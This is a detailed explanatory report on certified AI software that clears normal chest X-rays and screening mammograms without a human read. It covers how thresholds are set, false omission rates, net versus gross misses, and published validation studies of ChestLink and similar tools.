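# AI that reports normal chest X-rays and mammograms with no human read

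## What does it mean to report an exam with no human read?

Autonomous rule-out is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to report a medical image as normal without any clinician looking at it. The software gives each exam, such as a chest X-ray or a mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts), a score for how likely it is to show something abnormal. If the score falls below a chosen threshold, the software issues a normal report and the exam leaves the queue as "cleared". All other exams go to a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading medical images.

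Two products hold European certificates for this use. The imaging software developer Oxipit (2022) announced in March 2022 that its program ChestLink could report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. The company Sectra has since acquired Oxipit (*Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie).

The other product, Vara, comes from a Berlin company of the same name. Vara (2026) announced on 2 September 2026 that the software had been certified to report screening mammograms as normal on its own. According to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, the certificate covers only organised population screening and excludes women with symptoms.

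Both products have European market approval (the CE mark) as Class IIb devices, the second highest of four risk classes. MedTech Dive describes that class as medium to high risk.

### One chest X-ray and one mammogram

Suppose a family doctor sends a patient with a month-old cough for a chest X-ray. A radiographer takes the image, and it joins a queue. A radiologist then reads it with the doctor's request, compares it with any older images and writes a report, and the doctor decides what to do next. The wait can be long. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK had waited more than 30 days for a report.

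With autonomous rule-out, the X-ray goes to the software first. If the software's suspicion score is low enough, the referring doctor gets a normal report within minutes, and no radiologist sees the X-ray. Otherwise, the X-ray joins the radiologist's queue as before. ChestLink, made by Oxipit, never reports disease and passes on any X-ray it cannot clear with high confidence, so Oxipit expects most X-rays in that queue to be normal too.

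UK rules, however, define a report as a recorded clinical evaluation, which includes what the finding implies for the particular patient, so a label of normal or abnormal is not enough. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even after a normal X-ray. Software that works from the image alone may miss this need, so the workflow Nash and colleagues propose lets the referring doctor ask for a radiologist's review.

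Screening programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram because of their age, and a radiographer takes the images. European programmes usually use double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If both find nothing, the woman gets a letter saying so and another invitation some years later. If they disagree, a discussion or a third reader settles the matter. If suspicion remains, the programme recalls her for more tests.

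Under Vara's new certificate, neither radiologist reads a mammogram that the software classes as clearly normal. The company says every other mammogram goes to "at least one" radiologist, so the certificate alone does not guarantee two readers for the rest.

If the software is wrong, the patient with the cough has a doctor who knows about the cough and can question a normal result. The woman at screening has no symptoms for a doctor to follow up, so a cancer in a cleared mammogram will probably go undetected until she notices something herself or has her next screen. Such a cancer is called an interval cancer if it is diagnosed before the next scheduled screen. Some interval cancers also occur after double reading, which makes it harder to attribute them to the software.

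### Why normal exams come first

Most of the work in screening is confirming that nothing is wrong. Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff, writes in a post on the certificate that around 97% of screening mammograms are normal. At that rate, double reading 1,000 mammograms takes 2,000 reads, about 1,940 of which are of normal exams. Yao and Chae (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that a second reader improves detection but doubles the labour, even though the vast majority of exams are negative.

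The share of chest X-rays that are normal varies more by setting. Oxipit says up to 80% may show no abnormality in primary care, and the share is presumably far lower on hospital wards, where patients are sicker.

Radiologists are also scarce. Nash and colleagues put the UK shortfall at 30%, with a projected rise to 40% by 2028. Screening programmes face extra demand because several European countries are widening the age range they invite.

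Scarcity explains why departments want to hand over some reading. Oxipit gives two reasons for handing over only the normal exams. Radiologists often disagree about subtle findings on a flat grey image, so there may be no settled answer for software to match. Describing a disease properly also requires the patient's history, which the image does not contain. ChestLink therefore aims only at X-rays that any radiologist would call normal. This excludes many X-rays that are in fact normal. Even where 80% of X-rays are normal, Oxipit speaks of automating up to 30% of the daily workflow. That 30% is the clearance share, meaning cleared exams as a percentage of all the exams the system receives.

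### Four uses of AI that keep a reader

Radiology departments already use AI in other ways, and people call several of them "autonomous" or "triage." These uses differ in who still looks at the image.

Computer-aided detection, on sale for mammography since the early 2000s, marks regions for the radiologist to inspect but does not rate how suspicious they are. According to Vara, its recurring problem was that too many of the marked regions were harmless.

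About ten years ago, deep learning, the training of large neural networks on many example images, made it practical for software to also grade how suspicious an exam looks. A radiologist reads the exam with the grade alongside. Vara's software worked like this for years, and one of its functions came quite close to rule-out, though it only drafted the report for a radiologist. Grand Challenge's *Vara*, a product register entry based on the vendor's information, describes software that pre-fills the report for mammograms it rates as normal with very high confidence.

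Other software reorders the worklist. AuntMinnie's *CureMetrix wins FDA nod for mammo AI triage software* describes cmTriage, which lets radiologists sort mammograms so that suspicious ones come first. HealthDay's *AI Risk Stratification Can ID High-Risk Women From Screening Mammograms* (2026) reports a trial of a similar idea at a US safety-net facility, where Maggie Chung and colleagues used AI risk scores to choose which women to offer an immediate reading. The software flagged 525 of 4,145 mammograms as high-risk, 100 women accepted faster care, and 94 of them got an immediate read. Vara calls its rule-out mode "autonomous triage", a slightly unfortunate name, since "triage" in radiology software has often meant only this kind of sorting.

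AI can also replace one of the two readers in double reading. The software reads the mammogram independently, and a radiologist also reads it and may still see a cancer that the software misses. Vara (2025) obtained a certificate for this use on 15 October 2025, eleven months before the one for rule-out.

Autonomous rule-out is the only one of the five uses without that remaining reader, so no human reads the exams it clears. If the software wrongly clears an exam, the error goes into the final report.

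### Earlier cases in eye disease and tuberculosis

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, an imaging AI that makes diagnoses autonomously, in April 2018, before ChestLink was approved. Oxipit's announcement, *First autonomous AI medical imaging application*, is therefore wrong to call ChestLink the first. IDx-DR looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months, according to the American College of Physicians' *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018). No clinician interprets the photographs. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* says the manufacturer takes on contractual liability for the result, and calls this arrangement exceptional.

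Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the IDx-DR software on 900 people at ten primary care sites. The trial had to show that the software caught more than 85% of patients with more than mild diabetic eye disease, and it caught 87.2%. Missing about one patient in eight would look alarming in a chest X-ray service, but the existing alternative in eye screening often missed disease too. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye exams as often as recommended, and Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly caught only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard. The software also caught 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease.

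IDx-DR checks for one disease. In the trial, 11 participants had an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. The software was not designed to detect this and did not flag 6 of them. Reporting a chest X-ray as normal is a much broader claim, because it covers the lungs, the heart, the bones and anything else in the image.

Since 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) has said that software "may be used in place of human readers" of digital chest X-rays to screen for tuberculosis in people aged 15 and over, in populations where screening is recommended. The recommendation is conditional, and WHO rates the certainty of the evidence as low. The analysis behind it covered three products, according to the WHO statement in EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). WHO had approved six by June 2025, and it kept the recommendation in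 a newer guideline (WHO, 2025).

The software gives each X-ray a score, from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1. According to Scott and colleagues (2025), people who score above a threshold should have a laboratory test for the bacteria, and the software classifies everyone below it as negative. They add that the right threshold remains unclear for screening in the community, where few people have the disease.

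Both precedents arose largely where specialist readers were unavailable or patients did not reach them. In European breast screening, two radiologists already read every mammogram, so rule-out there has to compare well with an existing service.

### How to count the errors

Every study of a test's accuracy needs a reference standard, the judgement or follow-up that it treats as the truth. In the IDx-DR trial, this was a specialist reading centre's grading of separate photographs that covered a wider area of the same eyes.

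| | Disease by the reference standard | No such disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software refers the patient | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Software clears the patient | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

Sensitivity is the share of abnormal exams that the system does not clear, here 173 of 198 (87.4%). Specificity is the share of normal exams that it does clear, here 556 of 621 (89.5%). The published figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, come from a statistical model that Abràmoff and colleagues had specified in advance. The false omission rate is the share of cleared exams that were abnormal, here 25 of 581 (4.3%).

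The table leaves out 33 people whose photographs the software rejected for poor quality. Including them lowers the share of people cleared from 71% to 68%. Rejected photographs can also affect accuracy. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, sensitivity and specificity both fell when the analysis included patients with no usable photograph.

Of these measures, the false omission rate is the easiest to misread, because it depends heavily on how common the disease is. Nearly a quarter of the people in the table had the disease. Breast cancer is much rarer at screening. The Next Web gives detection rates of 5.7 and 6.7 per 1,000 women for the two groups in a large German study. For illustration, suppose that 60 of 10,000 mammograms show cancer and that a program has the sensitivity and specificity in the table. It would clear about 8,900 mammograms, including roughly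 8 with cancer. Its false omission rate would be only about 0.09%, even though it would have cleared about one in eight of the cancers. Even a program that cleared all 10,000 mammograms without analysing them would have a false omission rate of only 0.6%.

The reference standard can shift the results just as much. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory study, about ten points higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues think one likely reason is that the laboratory graders used the same photographs as the software, so disease that wasn't visible in them could not be counted as missed. A chest X-ray study has the same weakness if its reference standard is a radiologist's reading of the same X-ray.

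Human readers would also have missed some of the abnormalities in cleared exams. If a mammogram contains a faint cancer that both radiologists would have missed, clearing it lowers the software's measured sensitivity but leaves the woman no worse off. The more serious errors are net misses, abnormalities in cleared exams that the usual human reading would have reported. Counting net misses requires human readings of the same exams.

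Lowering the threshold for flagging an exam as abnormal raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. The software clears fewer exams, so it misses less disease but saves less work. Nash and colleagues cite chest X-ray studies that reached sensitivities above 99% with thresholds chosen for autonomous reporting. Specificity in those studies was between 28% and 67%, so 33% to 72% of the normal X-rays still went to a radiologist.

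## How does a system decide which exams are safe to clear?

An autonomous rule-out system has to check that it can handle the type of exam before it scores the exam and applies the threshold. According to Hardian Health's *Autonomous Radiology AI*, a normal report from ChestLink requires high confidence that the X-ray has no "actionable radiological findings", so ChestLink may clear an X-ray that shows an old, healed fracture.

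### From image to score

ChestLink issues a normal report only for patients aged 18 or over who stood upright while the beam passed from back to front, according to *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues, 2022). When patients are too ill to stand, radiographers usually image them from the front, often in bed, which enlarges the heart's outline and makes the image harder to judge. The documentation for *qXR*, another chest X-ray program, lists looser conditions: patients over six, standing or lying, with the beam in either direction.

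Ineligible exams reduce the share of reading that a department can save. If a system clears 20% of eligible X-rays, but 40% of a hospital's X-rays are ineligible bedside images, it clears only 12% of the total. Studies often exclude ineligible exams at the start. Keski-Filppula and colleagues excluded children, pregnant women, other views and images with technical faults, which left 9,579 of 10,000 X-rays.

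*Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* describes a test of a simple score based on Lunit INSIGHT CXR3, a product designed for another purpose. The product rates each X-ray from 0 to 100 for ten abnormalities, such as nodules, fluid around the lung and an enlarged heart. The researchers subtracted the highest rating from 100 and called the result "normality". An X-ray counted as normal if its normality was above a threshold, which required all ten ratings to be below a corresponding limit.

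Using the worst rating is cautious, because one suspicious finding is enough to keep the X-ray with a radiologist. But false alarms also add up: if each of ten checks independently flagged 5% of normal X-rays by mistake, only about 60% of normal X-rays would pass all ten. *TRUST* (Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to mammograms, which consist of several images. Its system clears an exam only if every image scores below the threshold.

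A score can reflect only the images that the software analyses. Lunit's program does not analyse earlier X-rays or side views. Some changes in the spine show only in side views. ChestLink can analyse these views, but that function was not yet available for the study by Keski-Filppula and colleagues.

Some systems estimate both the probability of cancer and how uncertain that estimate is. *AI Improves Mammogram Interpretation*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Dutch strategy in which an exam can be cleared only if both the probability and the uncertainty are low.

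### Setting the threshold

Developers have to choose a threshold by looking at the scores of exams whose outcomes they already know, because a score of 0.05 does not necessarily mean a 5% chance of disease. Shafie and colleagues, for example, trained their models on batches with one cancer image for every three without cancer, a far higher share of cancers than in screening, and they warn against reading the scores as probabilities.

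Developers usually start from a target sensitivity. RSNA's *Semiautonomous Deep Learning Breast Cancer Rule-out System for Screening Mammography* describes software with a threshold chosen for a sensitivity of either 99% or 97%. Mammograms that score below the threshold get the standard code for a negative exam. Testing a threshold on the exams used to choose it would make it look better than it is, so researchers split their data. The Dutch group chose its thresholds on one half and tested them on the other. Shafie and colleagues used 20% of their data for choosing and 80% for testing.

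The choice of threshold can depend on very few abnormal exams. Shafie and colleagues had 5,997 exams from a Canadian screening programme, 149 of them with cancer. They used 20% of the exams to choose thresholds, and that portion contained only 30 cancers. Missing one of the 30 would lower sensitivity to 96.7%, so to reach their 98% target they had to set the threshold low enough to catch them all. The threshold therefore effectively depended on the cancer with the lowest score. A model trained in the standard way met its sensitivity targets of 98% and 95% on the 20% but missed both on the remaining exams.

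Shafie and colleagues' own method uses the threshold during training. Before each round, they recalculate a provisional threshold, then penalise the model for every cancer image that scores below that threshold plus a safety margin. With the 98% target, the model cleared 19.7% of the Canadian test exams, compared with 15.5% for a version trained with a fixed threshold.

On a second data set, from the US and Australia, the new model cleared 14.3% and the standard one 7.0%, although the new model was slightly worse overall at ranking cancers above normal exams. Rule-out depends on the lowest scores, so a model's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to how many exams it can clear. This evidence comes from a preprint with modest numbers of cancers, so I would not put much weight on the exact gains.

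Scores also shift between sites. When Shafie and colleagues applied a model trained on the US and Australian exams to the Canadian ones, they did not change the model but chose a new threshold from Canadian data. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* describes an automated way to set separate chest X-ray thresholds for each finding and for inpatients and outpatients. Keski-Filppula and colleagues say that ChestLink's developers optimised it heavily for sensitivity, but do not report a threshold.

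Researchers define "specificity" differently across these studies, which can mislead anyone comparing them. The Lunit researchers chose a cautious threshold with a specificity of 95%. They counted a normal X-ray as the positive result, so their figure means that 95% of abnormal X-rays stayed with a radiologist. Most other researchers call this sensitivity.

### Clearance share and false omission rate

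At a given threshold, a system has a sensitivity (Se) and a specificity (Sp). Together with the share of exams that are abnormal (p), these determine how many exams the system clears and how many of the cleared exams are abnormal:

Clearance share: C = (1 − p) × Sp + p × (1 − Se)

False omission rate = p × (1 − Se) / C

The first part of C covers the normal exams that the system rightly clears, and the second part covers the abnormal exams it wrongly clears. Suppose a system has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 30%, in line with the chest X-ray studies that Nash and colleagues cite. Two hospitals each send it 10,000 chest X-rays.

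| | 70% abnormal | 20% abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-rays | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| Abnormal X-rays cleared (1%) | 70 | 20 |
| Normal X-rays | 3,000 | 8,000 |
| Normal X-rays cleared (30%) | 900 | 2,400 |
| All cleared X-rays | 970 | 2,420 |
| Clearance share | 9.7% | 24.2% |
| False omission rate | 7.2% | 0.8% |

The first hospital saves much less work and gets many more wrong reports. It has one wrong normal report for every 13 correct ones, compared with one for every 120 at the second. Only 30% of the first hospital's X-rays are normal, so better software could not clear much more than 30% of them without clearing more abnormal X-rays.

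The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same at both hospitals. They may differ, for example if disease in primary care is at an earlier stage and harder to see. The setting therefore matters a great deal. Soon after ChestLink was certified, Hardian Health criticised the lack of any public statement on whether ChestLink was for outpatients or emergency patients.

Many studies report the negative predictive value, the share of cleared exams that are truly normal. At the second hospital it is 99.2%, well above the 80% that clearing X-rays at random would give when 20% are abnormal. But clearing mammograms at random would also give 99.2% if 8 women in 1,000 had cancer.

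Imaging Technology News (2025) reports a mammography study in which the AI and radiologists had similar negative predictive values, 99.8% and 99.9%, even though the AI missed more than twice as many cancers. Its sensitivity was 74.4%, compared with 88.6% for radiologists. When the researchers also counted intermediate-risk results as positive, the AI's sensitivity rose to 94.0%, but the share of women it flagged rose from 14.0% to 41.8%.

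The false omission rate is more informative when compared with the share of all exams that were abnormal. For a rare disease, the ratio of the first to the second is close to (1 − sensitivity)/specificity. At the AI's first setting in the mammography study, this ratio was about 0.30, so a woman with a negative AI result had roughly 30% of the average woman's chance of having cancer. A woman with a negative reading by a radiologist had about 12% of that average chance.

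### Gross and net misses

These measures count gross misses, meaning every abnormal exam that the software clears, not only net misses. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. It uses 114,229 screening mammograms taken between 2006 and 2023 at one US institution. Doctors diagnosed breast cancer within 12 months of 864 of these mammograms (0.76%).

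Mirai, an open-source AI model, gave each mammogram a score for the risk of cancer within a year. Radiologists had already read all the mammograms in the normal way, so Bernstein and colleagues could simulate clearing the low scores and check what the radiologists had done with the same exams. They define three measures:

- The gross false omission rate is the ordinary false omission rate.
- The net false omission rate counts only the net misses, here the cancers in women whom the radiologists had recalled.
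- The adjusted net false omission rate subtracts any extra cancers that radiologists find in the remaining exams because the software has shortened their queue.

With a threshold of 0.20, the system would clear 85,220 mammograms, 223 of them with cancer. Radiologists had also missed 82 of these cancers, so the system would add 141 misses. Radiologists had missed another 66 cancers among the mammograms that the system would not clear. If a shorter queue helped them find 30% of those, or about 20 cancers, the net increase in misses would fall to 121.

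| | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared exams | 41,127 | 85,220 |
| Clearance share | 36% | 75% |
| Gross misses | 49 (0.12%) | 223 (0.26%) |
| Net misses | 30 (0.07%) | 141 (0.17%) |
| Adjusted net misses, assuming 30% | 0 | 121 (0.14%) |
| Recalls avoided in women without cancer | 2,444 | 5,803 |

The 2025 preprint, *Triage with AI*, gives the net rate at 0.20 as 0.017%, which is a misprint, since 141 of 85,220 is 0.17%.

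The zero in the table depends on radiologists finding 30% of the cancers they had missed among the exams that the system would not clear. At a threshold of 0.05, they had missed 129 such cancers, so finding 30% would add about 39, more than enough to offset the 30 net misses. But Bernstein and colleagues chose 30% only as an illustration, and nobody knows the true figure. If radiologists found 10%, the same threshold would leave about 17 net misses, and if they found none, it would leave all 30.

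Radiologists may do somewhat better on the remaining exams because they would have fewer to read, a larger share would contain cancer, and they would know that the software had not cleared them. Knowing this could also lead them to recall more patients unnecessarily. Nash and colleagues, writing about chest X-rays, raise the possibility that a queue with fewer easy exams could instead tire radiologists and weaken their sense of what normal looks like.

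Raising the threshold also clears additional exams with a higher rate of net misses. A threshold of 0.05 clears 41,127 exams, with one net miss per 1,371. Raising it to 0.20 clears another 44,093, with one net miss per 397 of these additional exams.

Bernstein and colleagues call the 0.20 threshold mathematically optimal because it maximises Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. J weights a percentage point of sensitivity and a percentage point of specificity equally, although in these data the first represents about 9 cancers and the second about 1,130 normal exams. Under this formula, clearing 130 or so more normal exams offsets one more missed cancer, a trade few screening programmes would openly choose.

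*Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (2023), by Fan, Thompson and colleagues, most of them at the FDA, proposes a method that makes such trade-offs explicit by assigning relative values to the possible outcomes. Bernstein and colleagues object that these values are hard to define and justify, and that the method ignores which cancers radiologists would have missed anyway. Under their own framework, someone must still decide how many net misses are acceptable for a given saving.

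Net misses would probably be higher in Europe than in this study. US programmes generally use one reader, and a second reader would have caught some of the cancers counted here as missed by both the software and the radiologist. The study also followed women for only 12 months, while European programmes usually leave two years or more between screens. Mirai analysed only standard mammograms, although the radiologists had tomosynthesis for some women.

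### Setting up ChestLink at a hospital

Oxipit tests ChestLink on each hospital's own X-rays before letting it report alone, because the share of abnormal exams and the behaviour of the scores vary between hospitals. Oxipit's *AI Autonomy in Medical Imaging*, written before certification, describes three stages.

The first is a retrospective analysis, which takes three weeks to three months. ChestLink processes up to a couple of years' worth of past X-rays, and staff compare its results with the radiologists' reports. They estimate the share that ChestLink could clear and examine possible misses case by case. Oxipit says the share can range from a few per cent to 60%, depending on the type of site, such as a primary care clinic or a specialist hospital. Oxipit's *Transforming Radiology Workflows* reports a share of 15–20% at Leiden University Medical Centre, based on tests on about 20,000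 X-rays.

In the second stage, ChestLink runs in the background on new X-rays while radiologists report all of them as usual. A dashboard shows which X-rays the software would have cleared and where the radiologist disagreed, and staff from Oxipit and the hospital meet regularly to review these cases. Some disagreements are errors in the comparison, such as a typing mistake in a report. In the study by Keski-Filppula and colleagues, 46 of 202 apparent misses occurred because text-analysis software had misread the radiologist's report.

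Oxipit's certification announcement instead describes this stage as one in which ChestLink produces reports, and Oxipit's medical staff and the hospital's radiologists then validate them. A radiologist who has already seen a normal report may be more inclined to agree with it, so running the software in the background gives a more independent comparison.

Both versions have a further weakness if staff review only the exams on which the software and the radiologist disagree. This review can lower the miss count by showing that a radiologist's finding was trivial, but it cannot reveal an abnormality that both overlooked. It is therefore a reasonable way to look for net misses but a poor way to count gross misses.

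In the third stage, ChestLink issues final reports for the X-rays it clears. The audit meetings continue, and staff can use the dashboard to trace each report back to its image. Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* recommends this mode for sites that already run a semi-autonomous workflow. Oxipit's general client guidance says that customers can adjust alerting thresholds during set-up or later, but does not specify whether these include ChestLink's threshold for clearing X-rays. If a site changed that threshold, its earlier test results would no longer apply.

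### How much a clean test proves

If a hospital checks n cleared exams and finds no misses, the actual false omission rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. If the actual rate is r, the chance of finding no misses in n exams is (1 − r)^n, which is about 5% when r is 3/n and smaller when r is higher. At 99% confidence, the upper limit is about 4.6/n.

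Oxipit's guidance gives a retrospective test of 5,000 to 10,000 past exams as an example. If ChestLink cleared 20% of them, staff would have 1,000 to 2,000 cleared exams to check. If they found no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate among cleared exams would be 0.3% for 1,000 exams or 0.15% for 2,000. That is informative for chest X-rays because abnormalities are common.

Breast screening needs far larger tests. If 8 women in 1,000 have cancer, 0.8% of mammograms cleared at random would have cancer. Finding no cancers in 375 cleared mammograms gives an upper limit of the same 0.8%. Showing that the share of cleared mammograms with cancer is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 cleared mammograms with no cancers.

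When a test finds misses, researchers can use the Clopper–Pearson method, an exact calculation that gives nearly the same answer as the rule of three when there are no misses. Shafie and colleagues used it at 99% confidence. Their upper limit of 0.70% corresponds to one missed cancer among the about 947 Canadian test exams their model cleared, a rate of 0.1%. They counted exams rather than images because several images of the same woman are not independent. About 2.5% of the women in their data had cancer, so the limit does not apply directly to a programme where the disease is rarer.

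The rule also applies to sensitivity, with n as the number of abnormal exams. A threshold that catches all 30 cancers in a sample could still miss up to about 10% of cancers in general, which helps explain why the standard model fell short of its targets on new exams. Supporting a sensitivity of 99% requires testing the software on about 300 cancers with no misses, or some 50,000 mammograms at a rate of 6 cancers per 1,000 women.

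## What did tests of ChestLink find?

Researchers in Denmark, Finland and England have each tested ChestLink on past chest X-rays. It would have cleared 8% to 18% of them. Up to one in ten of the cleared X-rays had some abnormality, but very few had one the researchers considered important. ChestLink sent no reports to patients' doctors in these tests, so the results show its accuracy but not its effect on care.

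### Patients and clearance shares

The Danish study has the strongest reference standard. Plesner, Müller and colleagues, in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), collected consecutive X-rays of 1,529 adults, taken in January 2020 at four hospitals in the Copenhagen region. The patients came from emergency departments, wards and outpatient clinics, and their median age was 69. For the reference standard, three chest radiologists classed the X-rays as critical, other remarkable, unremarkable or normal. ChestLink, which AuntMinnie identifies as the tool in the study, sorted them into only two groups, those it could confidently call normal and all others.

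The Danish definition of "normal" was strict. According to Nash and colleagues, it excluded even chronic changes and anatomical variants, and X-rays with minor, insignificant findings went into the "unremarkable" category. By this standard, 1,100 of the X-rays (72%) were abnormal, including 617 that were critically abnormal.

In Finland, Keski-Filppula and colleagues tested ChestLink on 9,579 X-rays taken of primary care patients in Oulu in 2019 and 2020. The test was not fully independent, because one of the five authors works at Oxipit, which also supplied the software that extracted findings from the radiologists' reports. The reference standard was the original report, but two radiologists re-read the X-rays that ChestLink had cleared and the original radiologist had reported as abnormal.

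The largest test took place at University Hospital Birmingham. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes the results that Sonam Vadera, a medical student, presented at the Radiological Society of North America's meeting in December 2024. Her team compared ChestLink's output with 82,761 existing reports on inpatients and outpatients. Text-analysis software sorted those reports into normal and abnormal.

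| | Denmark | Oulu | Birmingham |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1,529 | 9,579 | 82,761 |
| Normal by the reference standard | 28% | 48% | 45% |
| Share of normal X-rays cleared | 28% | 36% | 27% |
| Clearance share | 8.5% | 17.8% | About 12% |

ChestLink cleared 8.5% of all X-rays, 120 of them normal and 10 abnormal. Plesner and colleagues say it could report 7.8%, but that figure counts only the normal ones.

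ChestLink cleared about twice the share of X-rays in Oulu as in the Danish study, mainly because far more of the Oulu X-rays were normal. The same pattern appeared within the Danish study, where ChestLink could have reported between 6% and 12% of X-rays depending on where the patients came from, according to Links Medicus' *Study shows potential for autonomous reporting of normal chest radiographs* (2023). Outpatients had the highest share, at 11.6% (RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays*).

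Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, rate the Danish study at high risk of bias, partly because its mix of patients differs from the general population. The hospitals included specialist services for lung disease. The difference in patients is a serious limitation for anyone planning to screen healthy people, but matters much less for a hospital with similar patients.

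### Abnormalities in the cleared X-rays

In Denmark, 10 of the 130 cleared X-rays were abnormal, a false omission rate of 7.7%. One was critical. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* quotes the researchers calling it "a subtle pneumonic opacity", a faint shadow that suggests pneumonia. The other nine were in the less serious categories, "other remarkable" and "unremarkable".

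Plesner said that his team found no X-ray on which the software had made "a major mistake". That seems fair for these 130 X-rays, but the sample is small. It included one critical miss, so the actual rate of critical misses in cleared X-rays could be as high as about 4%, at 95% confidence.

The Oulu study found a far lower miss rate, with 9 misses among 1,701 cleared X-rays (0.5%), but only after the two radiologists' re-reading. The original reports described an abnormality in 156 of the cleared X-rays (9.2%). The radiologists dismissed 147 of these findings as insignificant, overdiagnosed or otherwise unremarkable. Typical examples were healed rib fractures, slight thickening of the lining around the lung and small strips of collapsed lung tissue.

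The nine remaining misses were:

- four slightly enlarged hearts
- four slight increases in lung opacity, which might indicate mild pneumonia
- one small collection of fluid beside a lung

Keski-Filppula and colleagues think the effect on patients is probably negligible. They argue that a slightly enlarged heart rarely needs urgent treatment and that doctors mostly use the patient's symptoms to decide how to treat mild pneumonia. ChestLink did not clear any X-ray with a reported lung mass, collapsed lung or pneumonia filling a whole lobe.

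Most of the dismissals seem reasonable, since findings such as healed rib fractures need no treatment. It is harder to accept that the researchers classed every finding visible only from the side as insignificant. They did this because ChestLink could analyse only frontal images at the time, not because of how much the findings mattered to patients. These findings included changes in the vertebrae and blunting of the angle at the back of the lung, which can be a sign of fluid. A department that takes side views could therefore lose some useful findings that are not included in the count of nine.

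The re-reading also improved the published accuracy figures. ChestLink's sensitivity was 99.8% after the re-reading, but would have been about 96.9% if judged against the original reports with text-analysis errors removed. The radiologists re-read only X-rays that ChestLink had cleared. Another 4,926 X-rays kept their abnormal label without being re-read, although many presumably showed nothing worse than an old rib fracture. If re-reading had changed half of those 4,926 labels to normal, sensitivity would have been 99.6%, and specificity would have fallen from 36.4% to 23.8%. The share of X-rays cleared and the nine misses would have stayed the same, so those results are more dependable.

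In Birmingham, ChestLink classed 9,821 X-rays as normal. Reports described an abnormality in 426 of them, and the researchers judged 15 of these disagreements clinically significant. AuntMinnie gives these figures as 4.3% and 0.15%, both as shares of the 9,821.

| Cleared X-rays with | Denmark | Oulu | Birmingham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any abnormality | 10 of 130 (7.7%) | 156 of 1,701 (9.2%) | 426 of 9,821 (4.3%) |
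| An important abnormality | 1 of 130 (0.8%) | 9 of 1,701 (0.5%) | 15 of 9,821 (0.15%) |

Much of the apparent conflict between the Danish and Finnish results disappears when they are compared on the same kind of abnormality, though the match is only approximate. "Important" means critical in the Danish column, and a slightly enlarged heart, which counted in Oulu, might not have qualified. The first row also uses the judgement of three specialists for Denmark, but findings mentioned in the original reports for the other two places.

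### Radiologists' reports on the same X-rays

Radiologists at the Danish hospitals had reported all these X-rays at the time, so Plesner and colleagues could compare those reports with the specialists' judgement. They classified each report by its wording and excluded 22 as insufficient, all of them on abnormal X-rays.

| Abnormal X-rays identified | Original reports | ChestLink |
|---|---|---|
| Any abnormality | 779 of 1,078 (72.3%) | 1,090 of 1,100 (99.1%) |
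| Critical abnormality | 558 of 597 (93.5%) | 616 of 617 (99.8%) |

The radiologists' reports missed 39 critical abnormalities and ChestLink missed one. This does not show that ChestLink reads X-rays better than radiologists do, because it also did not clear 309 of the 429 normal X-rays (72%), and any reader that flags that many normal X-rays will miss very little. A radiologist who did the same would send many healthy people for further tests.

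The 72.3% figure probably also overstates how much the radiologists missed. They were answering a doctor's question about a particular patient, so they may have left out old or trivial changes on purpose. The 93.5% figure for critical abnormalities is a better measure of real oversights, though the researchers still had to infer from their reports what each radiologist had noticed.

ChestLink's high sensitivity would not have caught the 39 missed critical cases either, because it never reports disease. If the hospitals had used ChestLink and the radiologists had read the remaining 1,399 X-rays exactly as before, they would have missed the same abnormalities in those X-rays. ChestLink could only have added misses among the 130 X-rays it cleared.

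At worst, the original reports had identified all ten abnormal X-rays that ChestLink cleared. The combined service would then have identified 769 of the 1,078 abnormal X-rays instead of 779, or 71.3% instead of 72.3%. The original reports probably missed some of the ten too, since they overlooked or omitted more than a quarter of all abnormalities. That would make the loss smaller, but the totals do not show how many of the ten they missed.

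The Danish results suggest that, at these hospitals, ChestLink would have removed 8.5% of the reading and made detection at most one percentage point worse. Any improvement would have to come from radiologists reading the remaining X-rays faster or more carefully, which the study did not test.

### What written reports can and cannot show

The Birmingham test took its truth labels from software that read what hospital staff had written about the X-rays, rather than from specialists judging every image. Researchers could therefore include more than 80,000 exams, over 50 times as many as in Denmark, and look for rare errors by examining only a few hundred disagreements.

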